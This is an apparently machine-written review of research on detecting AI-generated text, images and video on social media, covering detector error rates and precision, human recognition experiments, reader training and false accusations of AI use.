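# Detecting AI-generated content on social media: human judgement, automated detectors and user reactions

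## What AI-generated content is and how detection is measured

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model has produced, usually from a person's prompt. A generative model is software, such as ChatGPT for text or Midjourney for images, that has learned patterns from a very large body of human work and produces new material in the same forms. On social media, this material appears alongside posts that people wrote or filmed themselves, often with no notice of where it came from. Users try to spot it themselves, and programs called detectors estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. Platforms also attach AI labels, which tell users that AI made or altered a post.

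Researchers want to know how often these judgements are right, how people react to AI content, and whether the dislike many express in surveys has led them to use the platforms less. The answers depend heavily on what counts as AI-generated and which error rate a study reports.

### Generated, assisted and human-made posts

A post is human-made if a person produced it without a generative model, and fully AI-generated if a model produced all of it and the person supplied only the prompt. A post is AI-assisted if a person made it and a model then edited or extended it.

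Real posts fit these definitions badly. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reprints a popular LinkedIn post that gives hiring advice in four numbered points: pick the right people, agree on what they will deliver, give them proper tools, and get out of their way. A manager who wanted to publish something similar could write it herself, with or without a chatbot correcting the spelling. She could type her four points as fragments and have the chatbot turn them into 150 polished words, or ask it for four points and write them up in her own words. Or she could type "write a LinkedIn post about hiring" and paste in the result. The post might look much the same to a reader in each case.

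The first version is plainly human-made and the last plainly AI-generated, but the fragments and the borrowed points are harder to classify. Following an earlier benchmark called HART, *D2C-Routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats who supplied the content and who supplied the wording as separate questions. The manager's polished fragments are human content in AI wording, and the borrowed points are AI content in human wording. A single score from "human" to "AI" puts both somewhere in the middle, although they are close to opposites. Chen and colleagues' detector had the most difficulty distinguishing AI content that a person had reworded from text that was entirely AI-generated.

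Going through the post word by word doesn't help either. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) point out in *EditLens* that every word has an identifiable author when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, but no word does when a model paraphrases the person's paragraph, because the person's idea runs through every sentence the model reworded. This second kind of mixing is common. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked the model to modify their own text.

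In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write texts, most of them with access to a model, while software logged each insertion and deletion. On average, the model supplied about half of a text, and authorship switched between person and model about 23 times. Labelling such a text as either human or AI requires a cut-off. A text that is 40% AI counts as AI if the cut-off is 10%, but as human if it is 50%. The paper sets out seven definitions of AI-generated text, five of them already used in research, and the same text can count as AI-generated under one but not another.

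Companies and regulators have also had trouble classifying content made partly with AI. Pangram, which sells a text detector, replaced its two-way verdict with four categories. One of these, "light" assistance, covers surface changes such as spelling and grammar fixes, according to The Decoder. In the European Union, the first draft of a voluntary code on labelling separated fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. The law firm Ashurst summarises the first category as content with no authentic human-authored input. The second draft removed the distinction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

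Images raise the same difficulty. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator who used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator saw this as a minor adjustment, did not disclose it, and worried that a label would make viewers assume AI had made the whole post.

AI slop is a disparaging name for mass-produced, low-quality AI content. The term covers both origin and quality, but one does not determine the other. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, a 2025 paper on how to score such writing, points out that human text can strike readers as slop and that plenty of AI text does not. The manager's AI-polished fragments might make a useful post, and she could also write a bad post without AI. Detectors estimate only origin. People surveyed about slop may think of the worst AI content they have seen, so their answers may not apply to AI-assisted posts in general.

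### Error rates, base rates and precision

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the detector. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Neither rate tells a user what she most wants to know when a flag appears, which is how likely the flag is to be right. That is precision: the share of flagged items that really are AI-made. Precision depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, the share of all items in the feed that are AI-made:

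precision = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Take a detector that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and run it on 10,000 posts.

| | Test set, half AI | Feed, 10% AI | Feed, 1% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-made posts flagged | 4,500 | 900 | 90 |
| Human-made posts | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
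| Human-made posts flagged | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.1% | 98.9% |

The detector is the same in all three columns. When one post in ten is AI-made, about 91% of its flags are correct. When only one in a hundred is AI-made, about 48% are correct, so more than half of the flagged posts were written by people.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, rises as precision falls, because human posts make up more of the feed and the detector is right about nearly all of them. In the last column, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than the detector's accuracy.

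Accuracy on a balanced test can also mislead because it gives equal weight to missed AI posts and wrongly flagged human ones, even though most posts in a feed may be human. Suppose a second detector catches 99% of AI posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 94.5%, the same as the first detector's. In a feed of 10,000 posts, 1% of them AI-generated, it would flag 99 AI posts and 990 human ones, for a precision of 9%.

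Real detectors show a similar effect. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an AI-image detector with an ensemble of several detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher, and at a base rate of 1% its precision would be about 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, want evaluators to report precision under a stated base rate for a similar reason, though their concern is fraud by video call, not social media.

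Many papers instead report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-made item a higher score than a randomly chosen human-made one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC has the advantage of not depending on any one threshold. But it doesn't reflect the base rate, because it compares one AI item with one human item at a time. It also includes performance at thresholds that are unusable because they would flag a large share of human posts. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, therefore fix the false positive rate at 1% and report how much AI content the detector catches.

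The percentage a detector displays may not be the probability that AI wrote the text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". The number could be the fraction of sentences that look AI-like, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. For it to mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay, someone must have assumed a base rate, which the screen does not show.

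### Where the error rates come from

False positive rates are fairly easy to measure, because text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is almost certainly human. Wu and colleagues ran the EditLens detector on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from 2012 to 2022, and it put 6.56% of them in its top class, "AI-generated", a much higher rate than the 1% in the example above. If a detector with that false positive rate caught 90% of AI posts, its precision would be about 60% in a feed with 10% AI posts and about 12% in a feed with 1%.

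The false positive rate also depends on the kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds to give 1% false positives on benchmark text, but found higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.

A detector's measured error rate also depends on which verdicts count as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely called an essay "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Dycke and colleagues also counted "mixed" as AI, and on their co-writing data the same two detectors flagged 11.5% and 15.5% of the texts labelled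 human. That label covered texts that were less than half AI, so some of the flags are arguably correct, and the percentages combine detector errors with disagreement about what counts as human.

The true positive rate is harder to measure. Nobody knows which real posts are AI-made, so researchers usually generate AI text themselves and count how much of it the detector catches. This measures how well the detector works on the models and prompts they chose, but edited output or text from a newer model may be harder to catch. The admissions study gives no estimate of missed cases among its own applicants because there was no record of who had used AI.

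### Sensitivity and bias in human judges

People make the same two kinds of error, and a single accuracy figure is also an incomplete measure of their performance. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), each participant judged whether 18 videos were AI-generated or human-made. The average score was 62%, and individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%.

Two people can both score 62% on a test in which half the posts are AI-generated, yet make different errors. A suspicious reader might say "AI" to 80% of the AI posts and 56% of the human ones, while a trusting reader says it to 44% of the AI posts and 20% of the human ones. They have the same sensitivity, which is psychologists' term for the ability to tell the two kinds of post apart, but differ in response bias, which is how readily they say "AI". Sensitivity in this sense takes both error rates into account, whereas detector researchers use the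 word for the true positive rate alone. In a feed where 10% of posts are AI-generated, about six in seven of the posts the suspicious reader labelled "AI" would be by humans.

Measuring sensitivity separately from bias shows whether people have got better at the task or merely warier. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught them just to answer "AI" more often. Their sensitivity rose clearly, while the shift in bias was small and not statistically significant, so the training seems to have improved their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. Bias can also run towards trust, as in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), where participants leaned towards answering "human", especially for social media posts.

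### What counts as evidence of a backlash

Researchers study user reactions to AI content in three ways. They survey people about their attitudes to it. They also measure responses to labels, mostly through experiments in which some participants see a post marked as AI-made and others see the same post unmarked. Because the content is identical, any difference in response comes from what readers believe about its origin. To study behaviour towards unlabelled posts, researchers use platform records of engagement (likes, comments and shares) on posts that a detector has classified without the readers' knowledge.

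The same person may tell a pollster that she is sick of AI slop, rate a post lower because it is labelled as AI, and an hour later like a manager's hiring advice without suspecting that AI wrote it. Wu and colleagues found that posts with higher AI scores drew slightly more engagement than the same author's other posts, and contrasted this with surveys in which people complain about AI content. The two findings are compatible if readers often fail to notice the AI, or if they mind it less in a post they find useful.

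Platform use means whether people keep an account, how often they open the app and how long they stay. A survey of attitudes doesn't measure this, because someone can resent what a feed has become and still open it because their friends or customers are there. A label experiment typically records reactions to a handful of posts in a setting where participants have no account to close, so it doesn't show whether they would leave a platform either.

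Engagement seems to be a more relevant measure, but it counts only the people who still use the platform. If 100 readers leave ten reactions each, the platform records 1,000. If 20 of them quit and the other 80 leave 12 or 13 each, the total is still about 1,000. The LinkedIn data include reactions and comments per post, but not how long users stayed on the platform. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that AI helps individual authors while making the platform worse for everyone. Testing this would require records of visits and time spent, and a way to separate the effect of AI posts from other reasons people gradually stop using an app.

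## How well people recognise AI-written text

Most experiments suggest that ordinary readers are only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text, and they are often confident in their wrong answers. A few people who use chatbots heavily for writing do far better, at least on long articles.

### Results from 30 recent studies

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 22,541 records. Ramos checked them in order of relevance and stopped after 1,200 because the last 100 had produced nothing usable. Thirty studies met the criteria, covering material including restaurant reviews, radiology reports, cloned voices and pictures of faces. Four of them had two sets of results each, so the review contains 34 accuracy estimates.

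The whole 95% confidence interval lay above 50% for all three voice estimates and three of the seven image estimates, but for only two of the 24 text estimates.

In one of the two text studies, 576 Hungarian speakers correctly named the source of narrative texts 66% of the time. In the other, by Kober and colleagues, 21 women held conversations with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Participants who knew this in advance were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Social media users are usually in the second group's position, because nobody warns them that a particular post might be AI-generated. Most people don't even consider that a personal message might be AI-generated, according to Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*.

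The count of two in 24 probably understates readers' ability, because of how Ramos had to calculate the intervals. Most studies report only the overall accuracy, not each rater's score. Ramos therefore assumed that everyone in a study was about equally accurate, and used the number of raters as the sample size. A study with 20 raters then needs about 72% accuracy for its interval to lie entirely above 50%, even if each rater judged hundreds of texts. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written personal statements. With a sample size of two, the interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so this result does not count as clearly better than chance.

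The studies' conclusions are also hard to compare, because similar accuracies led to opposite conclusions. Seventeen studies concluded that people can't reliably recognise AI content, including one with an accuracy of 67% from six raters. Six concluded that people can, including the Hungarian study, with an accuracy of 66%. For application statements, essays and manuscripts, Ramos puts the average accuracy, weighted by sample size, at 58%, which suggests that readers have a slight ability to recognise AI text.

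The review's search covered a single database and stopped early, so it also missed relevant work, such as *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), a Czech experiment with 254 readers that seems to meet the review's criteria.

### Tests on news and social media posts

Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) ran an experiment at Temple University using text close to what people see in a feed. For *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, they collected 48 posts of about 50 words each that news organisations and science publications had put on Facebook, X and blogs, many of them from 2011 to 2014. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote a post on the same topic as each one. The 194 participants, aged 18 to 34, judged the posts one at a time and got 57% right. They recognised 53% of the AI posts and mistook 39% of the human posts for AI.

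In a feed where 10% of posts are AI-made, those two rates give a precision of about 13%, meaning that about 13% of the posts such a reader suspects are AI-made. That is barely better than the 10% expected from picking posts at random.

The same participants also saw pairs of comments, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and picked the human comment 78% of the time. Comparing two texts directly is easier than judging one alone, but this explains only a small part of the difference. In the standard statistical model of such tasks, someone who scores 57% on single texts should score about 60% when choosing between two texts of the same difficulty. ChatGPT's comments were therefore probably much easier to spot than its news posts. In a real comment section, though, readers don't know that exactly one of any two comments is AI-generated.

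Individual scores varied widely, and the best tenth of participants judged more than 70% of the posts correctly. People who did well on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns, were also better at recognising AI posts and comments. Empathy made no difference. Heavy users of smartphones and social media were more likely to take AI posts for human ones. Overall, they were not significantly worse at telling the two apart, so they may have been more trusting.

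Chein and colleagues used ChatGPT's output almost unchanged. In Temple University's account of the study, Chein says that AI text becomes much more convincing when a person refines it or picks the best of several attempts. Many people who post AI text presumably do this.

A newer study of news text, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reports that people can't tell human from machine writing at all, but its design makes this hard to establish. The study collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on a website called JudgeGPT. Participants used one slider to rate whether a person or a machine had written a news fragment, and another to rate whether the news was genuine. Average ratings on the first slider were practically the same for human and machine text, and didn't differ significantly between six language models, which ranged from GPT-4o to small models that anyone can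 download.

However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If participants saw the fragments in those proportions, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human text, too few to reliably detect a slight ability to distinguish the two. Ratings of AI text alone mostly reflect response bias. Two readers might both rate AI fragments at the middle of the scale on average, even if only one of them rates human fragments much higher. The published counts also conflict, because Loth and colleagues write that each participant judged at least five fragments, but 1,054 people doing so would have produced at least 5,270 judgements, not 2,318.

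Readers are still inaccurate when they judge whole accounts, which give them more material than single posts. In an early experiment at the University of Notre Dame, people and AI bots discussed politics on a private server running Mastodon, a social networking platform. The human participants tried to identify the bots after each of three four-day rounds, as Wampler (2024) describes in *AI among us*. They were wrong 58% of the time, according to the World Economic Forum's *Social media users struggle to spot AI bots during political debates*.

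Someone who trusts nearly every account will be wrong more than half the time if most accounts are bots, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that people mistook signs of a bot for signs of a human. The only estimate clearly below 50% in Ramos's review also came from people judging social media accounts, in an experiment by Saucier and colleagues with 565 participants.

People did somewhat better with whole discussions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), language models generated Reddit-style threads, and participants failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases. Many said the AI threads were too polite and formal, without the slang and swearing of real Reddit users. They also noticed that AI speakers avoided taking a clear side and rarely told personal stories.

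These experiments compare human text with AI text, but many real posts are AI-assisted. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms...* also included human text that AI had edited lightly or heavily, and text that AI had expanded from bullet points. Raters put 19% of the texts in the right category, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five categories. They correctly identified five of the 30 texts written entirely by people, calling 13 of the others AI-written and 12 a mixture. They recognised three of the 30 texts that AI had written from scratch.

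### The cues that mislead readers

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* that readers' errors in recognising AI-written text are not random, because readers share some wrong ideas about how AI writes. Their six experiments, from before ChatGPT's release, had 4,600 participants and used 7,600 short self-descriptions. Some came from real profiles on the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru (Stanford HAI, *Was this written by a human or AI?*, 2023). Language models customised for each setting wrote the others.

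In Jakesch and colleagues' three main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a person or AI had written a profile 50 to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right improved their accuracy. Yet participants agreed with each other slightly more than they would have by chance. The researchers then compared the features that made readers suspect AI with those that AI-written profiles had.

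| Feature of the profile | What readers inferred | What the profiles showed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | More common in AI profiles |
| Repetition | AI | More common in AI profiles |
| Grammatical errors | AI | More common in human profiles |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | More common in human profiles |
| First-person pronouns | Human | No clear difference |
| Family topics | Human | No clear difference |

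The profiles did contain useful cues. The researchers asked 1,300 other people whether a profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without mentioning AI. A simple rule that called a profile AI-generated if at least one in three of these raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Participants who judged the source directly were right 51.7% of the time, apparently because the misleading cues cancelled out the useful ones. Software can also use patterns that readers overlook, such as those *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* found in Japanese texts.

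Readers' shared misconceptions about AI-written text are easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained a program to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and used it to select AI profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles by real people. Something similar may happen in politics. *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which people found AI-generated debate answers more authentic and relevant than the politicians' real ones. However, these ratings measure how authentic an answer seems, and people might give the same rating to an answer they knew was AI-generated.

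Readers can also mistake fluency for a sign of human writing. Milička and colleagues showed Czech readers pairs of texts, each about 100 words long, that continued the same passage. A person had written one and GPT-4o the other. Readers found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Among participants who received no feedback, those most confident in an answer were right less than half the time.

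Outside experiments, "AI-generated" can simply mean that a reader thinks the writing is bad. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in about 4% of the reviews, and in 35% of those for books about generative AI. Some used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow, formulaic writing. Others cited concrete evidence that readers can use without judging style, such as chatbot replies pasted into the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. For a few books, several reviewers cited such evidence independently. Dibia measured only what reviewers suspected, not how often they were right.

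### Readers who use chatbots for writing

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, collected 150 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, they had a language model write an article with the same title and a similar length. Five people who often used chatbots for tasks such as editing and copywriting judged whether each of the 300 articles was AI-written and explained why. Their majority verdict was wrong on one article.

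Four other people, who either never used chatbots or didn't use them for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. On the same 60 articles, the experienced readers each flagged, on average, 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones.

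The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. Sentence structure came next, at 36%, and included the habit of always listing three items. The experienced readers also noticed when every quoted expert sounded the same. Human reporters kept writing "says", while AI articles switched between verbs such as "notes" and "explains". One reader looked for names, because Emily or Sarah appeared in about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude.

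The inexperienced readers thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, much as Jakesch and colleagues' participants had, while the experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI. In the Czech study, too, readers who received no feedback did better if they had agreed beforehand that AI writes grammatically correct text.

A group of five is too small to show how common this skill is, and Russell and colleagues didn't choose the five at random. One of their first recruits was almost perfect at recognising AI text, so they looked for four more people with a similar background. All four did well, which supports a link with experience. But all five used chatbots for writing and editing, so their skill with prose may matter as much as their familiarity with AI.

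Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they recognised its writing. They asked about AI use of any kind, and most of their participants were students or graduates in their twenties. Russell and colleagues' four inexperienced readers included people who used chatbots only for tasks other than writing, and who might have counted as AI users in Milička's study. Reworking a model's prose line by line could teach someone its patterns in a way that asking it for answers does not.

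An individual's judgement can be much less reliable than the majority verdict, and people scrolling through a feed have no panel to outvote their mistakes. One of the five readers recognised more than 90% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same reader caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had told o1-pro which habits to avoid. The reader had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Another reader relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round with Claude, whose typical vocabulary was unfamiliar to the reader.

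The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, only about a third of its flags would be correct in a feed where 1% of posts are AI-made.

### From long articles to short posts

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and several of their readers' best cues depend on longer text. A 50-word post rarely quotes three experts or builds up to a vague, optimistic conclusion. It may contain only one word that suggests AI, or none, and people also use words like "crucial". When the experienced readers wrongly labelled a human-written article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary.

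The articles were also professional, edited prose. Social media posts are more informal, which could help readers spot AI text if a model sounds too polished for the setting, as it did in the Reddit-style threads. But a model told to write casually can produce the contractions and slang that fooled one of the five, which could make its text harder to spot.

Experiments on length have had conflicting results. Chein and colleagues' participants recognised longer AI posts more often than shorter ones. In the Reddit-style threads, length made no significant difference. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* found the reverse of Chein and colleagues' result. People identified the source of survey answers 76% of the time, but the odds of a correct identification fell by 6.1% with each extra word, so ten extra words would nearly halve the odds. The texts differed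 in much more than length, so none of these results shows how well the five experienced readers would do on a LinkedIn post or a reply on X.

Paying such readers to check posts is not practical on a large scale either. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article and regard automated systems as the only realistic option for moderating online forums.

### Training ordinary readers

Early attempts to train people to recognise AI-written text achieved little. Before ChatGPT, Clark and colleagues gave people written advice, labelled examples, or human and AI texts to compare. Milička and colleagues report that only the examples improved accuracy significantly, to about 55% according to Dibia. Jakesch and colleagues gave participants immediate feedback, but their accuracy was only 51.2%.

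Milička and colleagues had more success with feedback. They randomly assigned 254 readers to two groups, and each reader judged 17 pairs of texts that counted towards the result. One group learned after every pair which text a human had written, while the other saw its results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback got 65.1% right, compared with 55.4% for the other group. Its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, whereas the other group didn't improve.

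Every pair contained one human and one AI text, so readers couldn't raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious. The feedback seems to have weakened their stereotypes about AI writing. Without it, readers tended to pick out the AI text when it was more static and formal than the human one, and they did worse when it wasn't. With feedback, these style differences mattered much less, and readers were less likely to assume that the more readable text was human. High confidence also became a better guide to whether an answer was right.

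Differences in the task and the models may explain why feedback worked here but not for Jakesch and colleagues. The Czech readers could compare two texts on the same subject and then see both correctly labelled, while Jakesch and colleagues' participants judged separate profiles. Jakesch and colleagues had also customised their model to write profiles, which may have removed patterns that readers could have learned to spot. GPT-4o was given only a general instruction to continue each passage in the same style.

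After feedback, the Czech readers still misjudged one pair in three, although comparing pairs is easier than judging single posts. They practised and took the test in one session, with text from one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill lasts or works on other models. The reader who did well on GPT-4o and Claude failed on o1-pro, which suggests that the skill may need regular updating.

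Another approach is to help people as they read. In Northwestern University's *AI or Human?*, participants judge short social media texts with an "explanation hint" beside each one. Such hints could save readers from memorising each new model's writing patterns, but the hints would have to be accurate, and readers would have to know when to ignore them.

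## How well people recognise AI-generated images and video

In most recent experiments, people correctly classify between 50% and 75% of images and videos as AI-generated or real. Accuracy depends heavily on which generator produced the material and on whether someone selected the generator's most convincing results. In some settings, people mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones more often than they mistake AI-generated ones for real.

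### Visual cues and newer generators

Early image generators made mistakes that people could learn to spot, such as hands with six fingers, gibberish on shop signs, waxy skin, and shadows pointing in directions that no single light source could produce. In early AI videos, objects merged into each other or moved in physically impossible ways.

People still look for these flaws. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI work out together whether a picture or clip is real, and anyone who calls something AI must give a reason. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) used language models to sort about 10,000 comments by their reasoning. About 70% of the reasoning was about things commenters could see or hear, such as anatomy, lighting and lettering. Only 4% involved tracing the item to its source, a method that works however good the generator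 is.

Many of the old flaws have become rare. By the US election of November 2024, *Disconnected from reality*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024), already described hands, reflections, the whites of the eyes and lettering as outdated or flawed clues. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed image generators available up to October 2026. Several developers now advertise legible text in many languages, although small type and some scripts can still go wrong. Google's Nano Banana Pro can keep five people looking the same from one image to the next, so a series of matching pictures is weak evidence that an event happened. Users can also tell a model to redo only one part of a picture, so they can fix a bad hand before posting the image. Skin is also a poor clue because phone cameras and beauty filters smooth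 real faces too.

These are mostly developers' descriptions of their own products, but the results of an experiment with 136 people are consistent with them. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), participants judged photographs like those customers submit in disputes, such as pictures of spoiled food and cracked screens, mixed with AI versions from six generators. They recognised 93% of the images by Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those by Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0 as AI-generated. The rate was 52.5% for GPT-Image-1.5, 51% for Flux-2-Max and 48.5% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the model behind Nano Banana Pro.

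Tan and colleagues describe the results for the last two as indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too pessimistic. Participants called 48.5% of Gemini's images AI, compared with 36% of the real photographs, so they could tell them apart slightly better than chance.

The old cues also led participants to reject real pictures. They called 51% of the real receipts AI-generated, often because of creases, warping or misaligned print, all normal on a till receipt. Considering whether the scene made sense sometimes worked better. One participant rejected an AI picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes because nobody would serve the two together. Removing that clue would take a more sensible prompt rather than better rendering.

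### A web experiment with realistic portraits

People do worst when someone has chosen the AI images for their realism. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, built a website where visitors saw 20 pictures of men and women from a pool of 120, one at a time, and labelled each "Real" or "AI". The real pictures came from CC12M, a public collection of captioned web images. Pavão used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result.

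In 233 sessions, 165 people gave the right answer 53.8% of the time. They correctly identified 55.8% of the real photographs and 51.8% of the AI images, and those who played again hardly improved. Pavão defends hand-picking the images by arguing that people who post AI portraits also choose their best attempts. That seems fair for portraits meant to pass as real, but much of the AI imagery in a feed is probably easier to spot.

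Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image received only about 39 judgements on average, so chance explains some of this spread, but would rarely produce all of it. An average close to 50% can therefore include images that most people classify correctly and others that most people get wrong. Pavão suggests that lighting, framing and pose explain the differences between images, but did not test this.

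Participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average. Quick answers were about as accurate as guesses, and slower ones were more accurate. The curves for right and wrong answers crossed at about 15 seconds. Pavão concludes that careful inspection helps and that people scrolling through a feed would probably do even worse.

Tan and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants were right 72% of the time in the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% of the time in the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. In both experiments, people chose how long to look. They may have taken longer because they were careful, which would raise accuracy, or because the image was hard, which would lower it. To find out whether looking longer helps, researchers would have to assign viewing times at random.

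### Political images and the lean towards "AI"

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* describes an experiment in which 1,800 participants judged political images that had circulated on social media. The images were drawn at random from a pool of forty, half AI-generated and half authentic, with a balance of pro-Democrat and pro-Republican pictures.

Participants correctly identified 81.81% of the AI images but only 64.14% of the real photographs. They called 58.83% of all the images AI-generated, although only 50% were.

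Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures sensitivity and response bias. It starts from the true positive rate (81.81%) and the false positive rate (100% − 64.14% = 35.86%), which psychologists call the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The z function converts each rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

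sensitivity: d′ = z(0.8181) − z(0.3586) = 0.908 + 0.362 ≈ 1.27

criterion: c = −½ × (z(0.8181) + z(0.3586)) = −½ × (0.908 − 0.362) ≈ −0.27

The theory assumes that every image looks artificial to some degree, and that AI images look more so on average. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for AI and real images, in standard deviations. At 0, viewers can't tell the two kinds apart. At 1.27, a random AI image looks more artificial than a random real one about 82% of the time. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of only about 0.19 for Pavão's portraits. The political images may have been easier because nobody had selected them for realism.

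The criterion measures response bias, meaning how artificial an image must look before the viewer calls it AI. A criterion of 0 puts the cut-off exactly halfway between the averages for real and AI images. A negative value means that the viewer needs less evidence than that, so they call an image AI when it looks equally like either kind. A criterion of −0.27 is a moderate bias towards answering "AI".

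On a test in which half the images are AI-generated, the lean towards calling images AI-generated makes almost no difference to accuracy. Viewers with the same sensitivity and no lean would get about 74% right, compared with 73% in the experiment. The lean matters more in a feed where most images are real. If 100 out of 1,000 political images were AI-generated, viewers with the experiment's error rates would catch about 82 of them but would also doubt about 323 of the 900 real photographs, so four in five of their suspicions would be wrong. Without the lean, they would catch eight fewer AI images (about 74) but doubt almost 90 fewer real photographs (about 236).

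Participants doubted some authentic photographs more than others, and often rejected those that conflicted with their partisan views. Older adults did worse than younger ones, and women did worse than men, which the researchers had not expected. Knowing more about generative AI mainly helped people recognise AI images. Participants who were more willing to consider evidence against their own beliefs were better at recognising both AI-generated and authentic images.

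### False accusations on social media

Jacobs and colleagues examined a random sample of 300 posts on X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the 2024 election and mentioned AI. Users who assessed a particular item were wrong 52% of the time, and they more often mistook authentic content for AI-generated content than the other way round. This figure doesn't apply to social media users in general, because someone who sees nothing odd about a photograph has no reason to post about whether AI made it.

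In a post with 1.7 million impressions, one user claimed that a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated and included a screenshot of a detection tool giving a 92% chance that it was artificial. Fact-checkers found that the photograph was authentic, but other users took the screenshot as proof and pointed to hands, arms and shadows that looked suspicious to them. In a post with 5 million views, another user claimed that an audio detector had rated a recording of a phone call from Joe Biden to Harris 98% likely to be AI-generated. According to the detector's maker, the user had uploaded a different clip.

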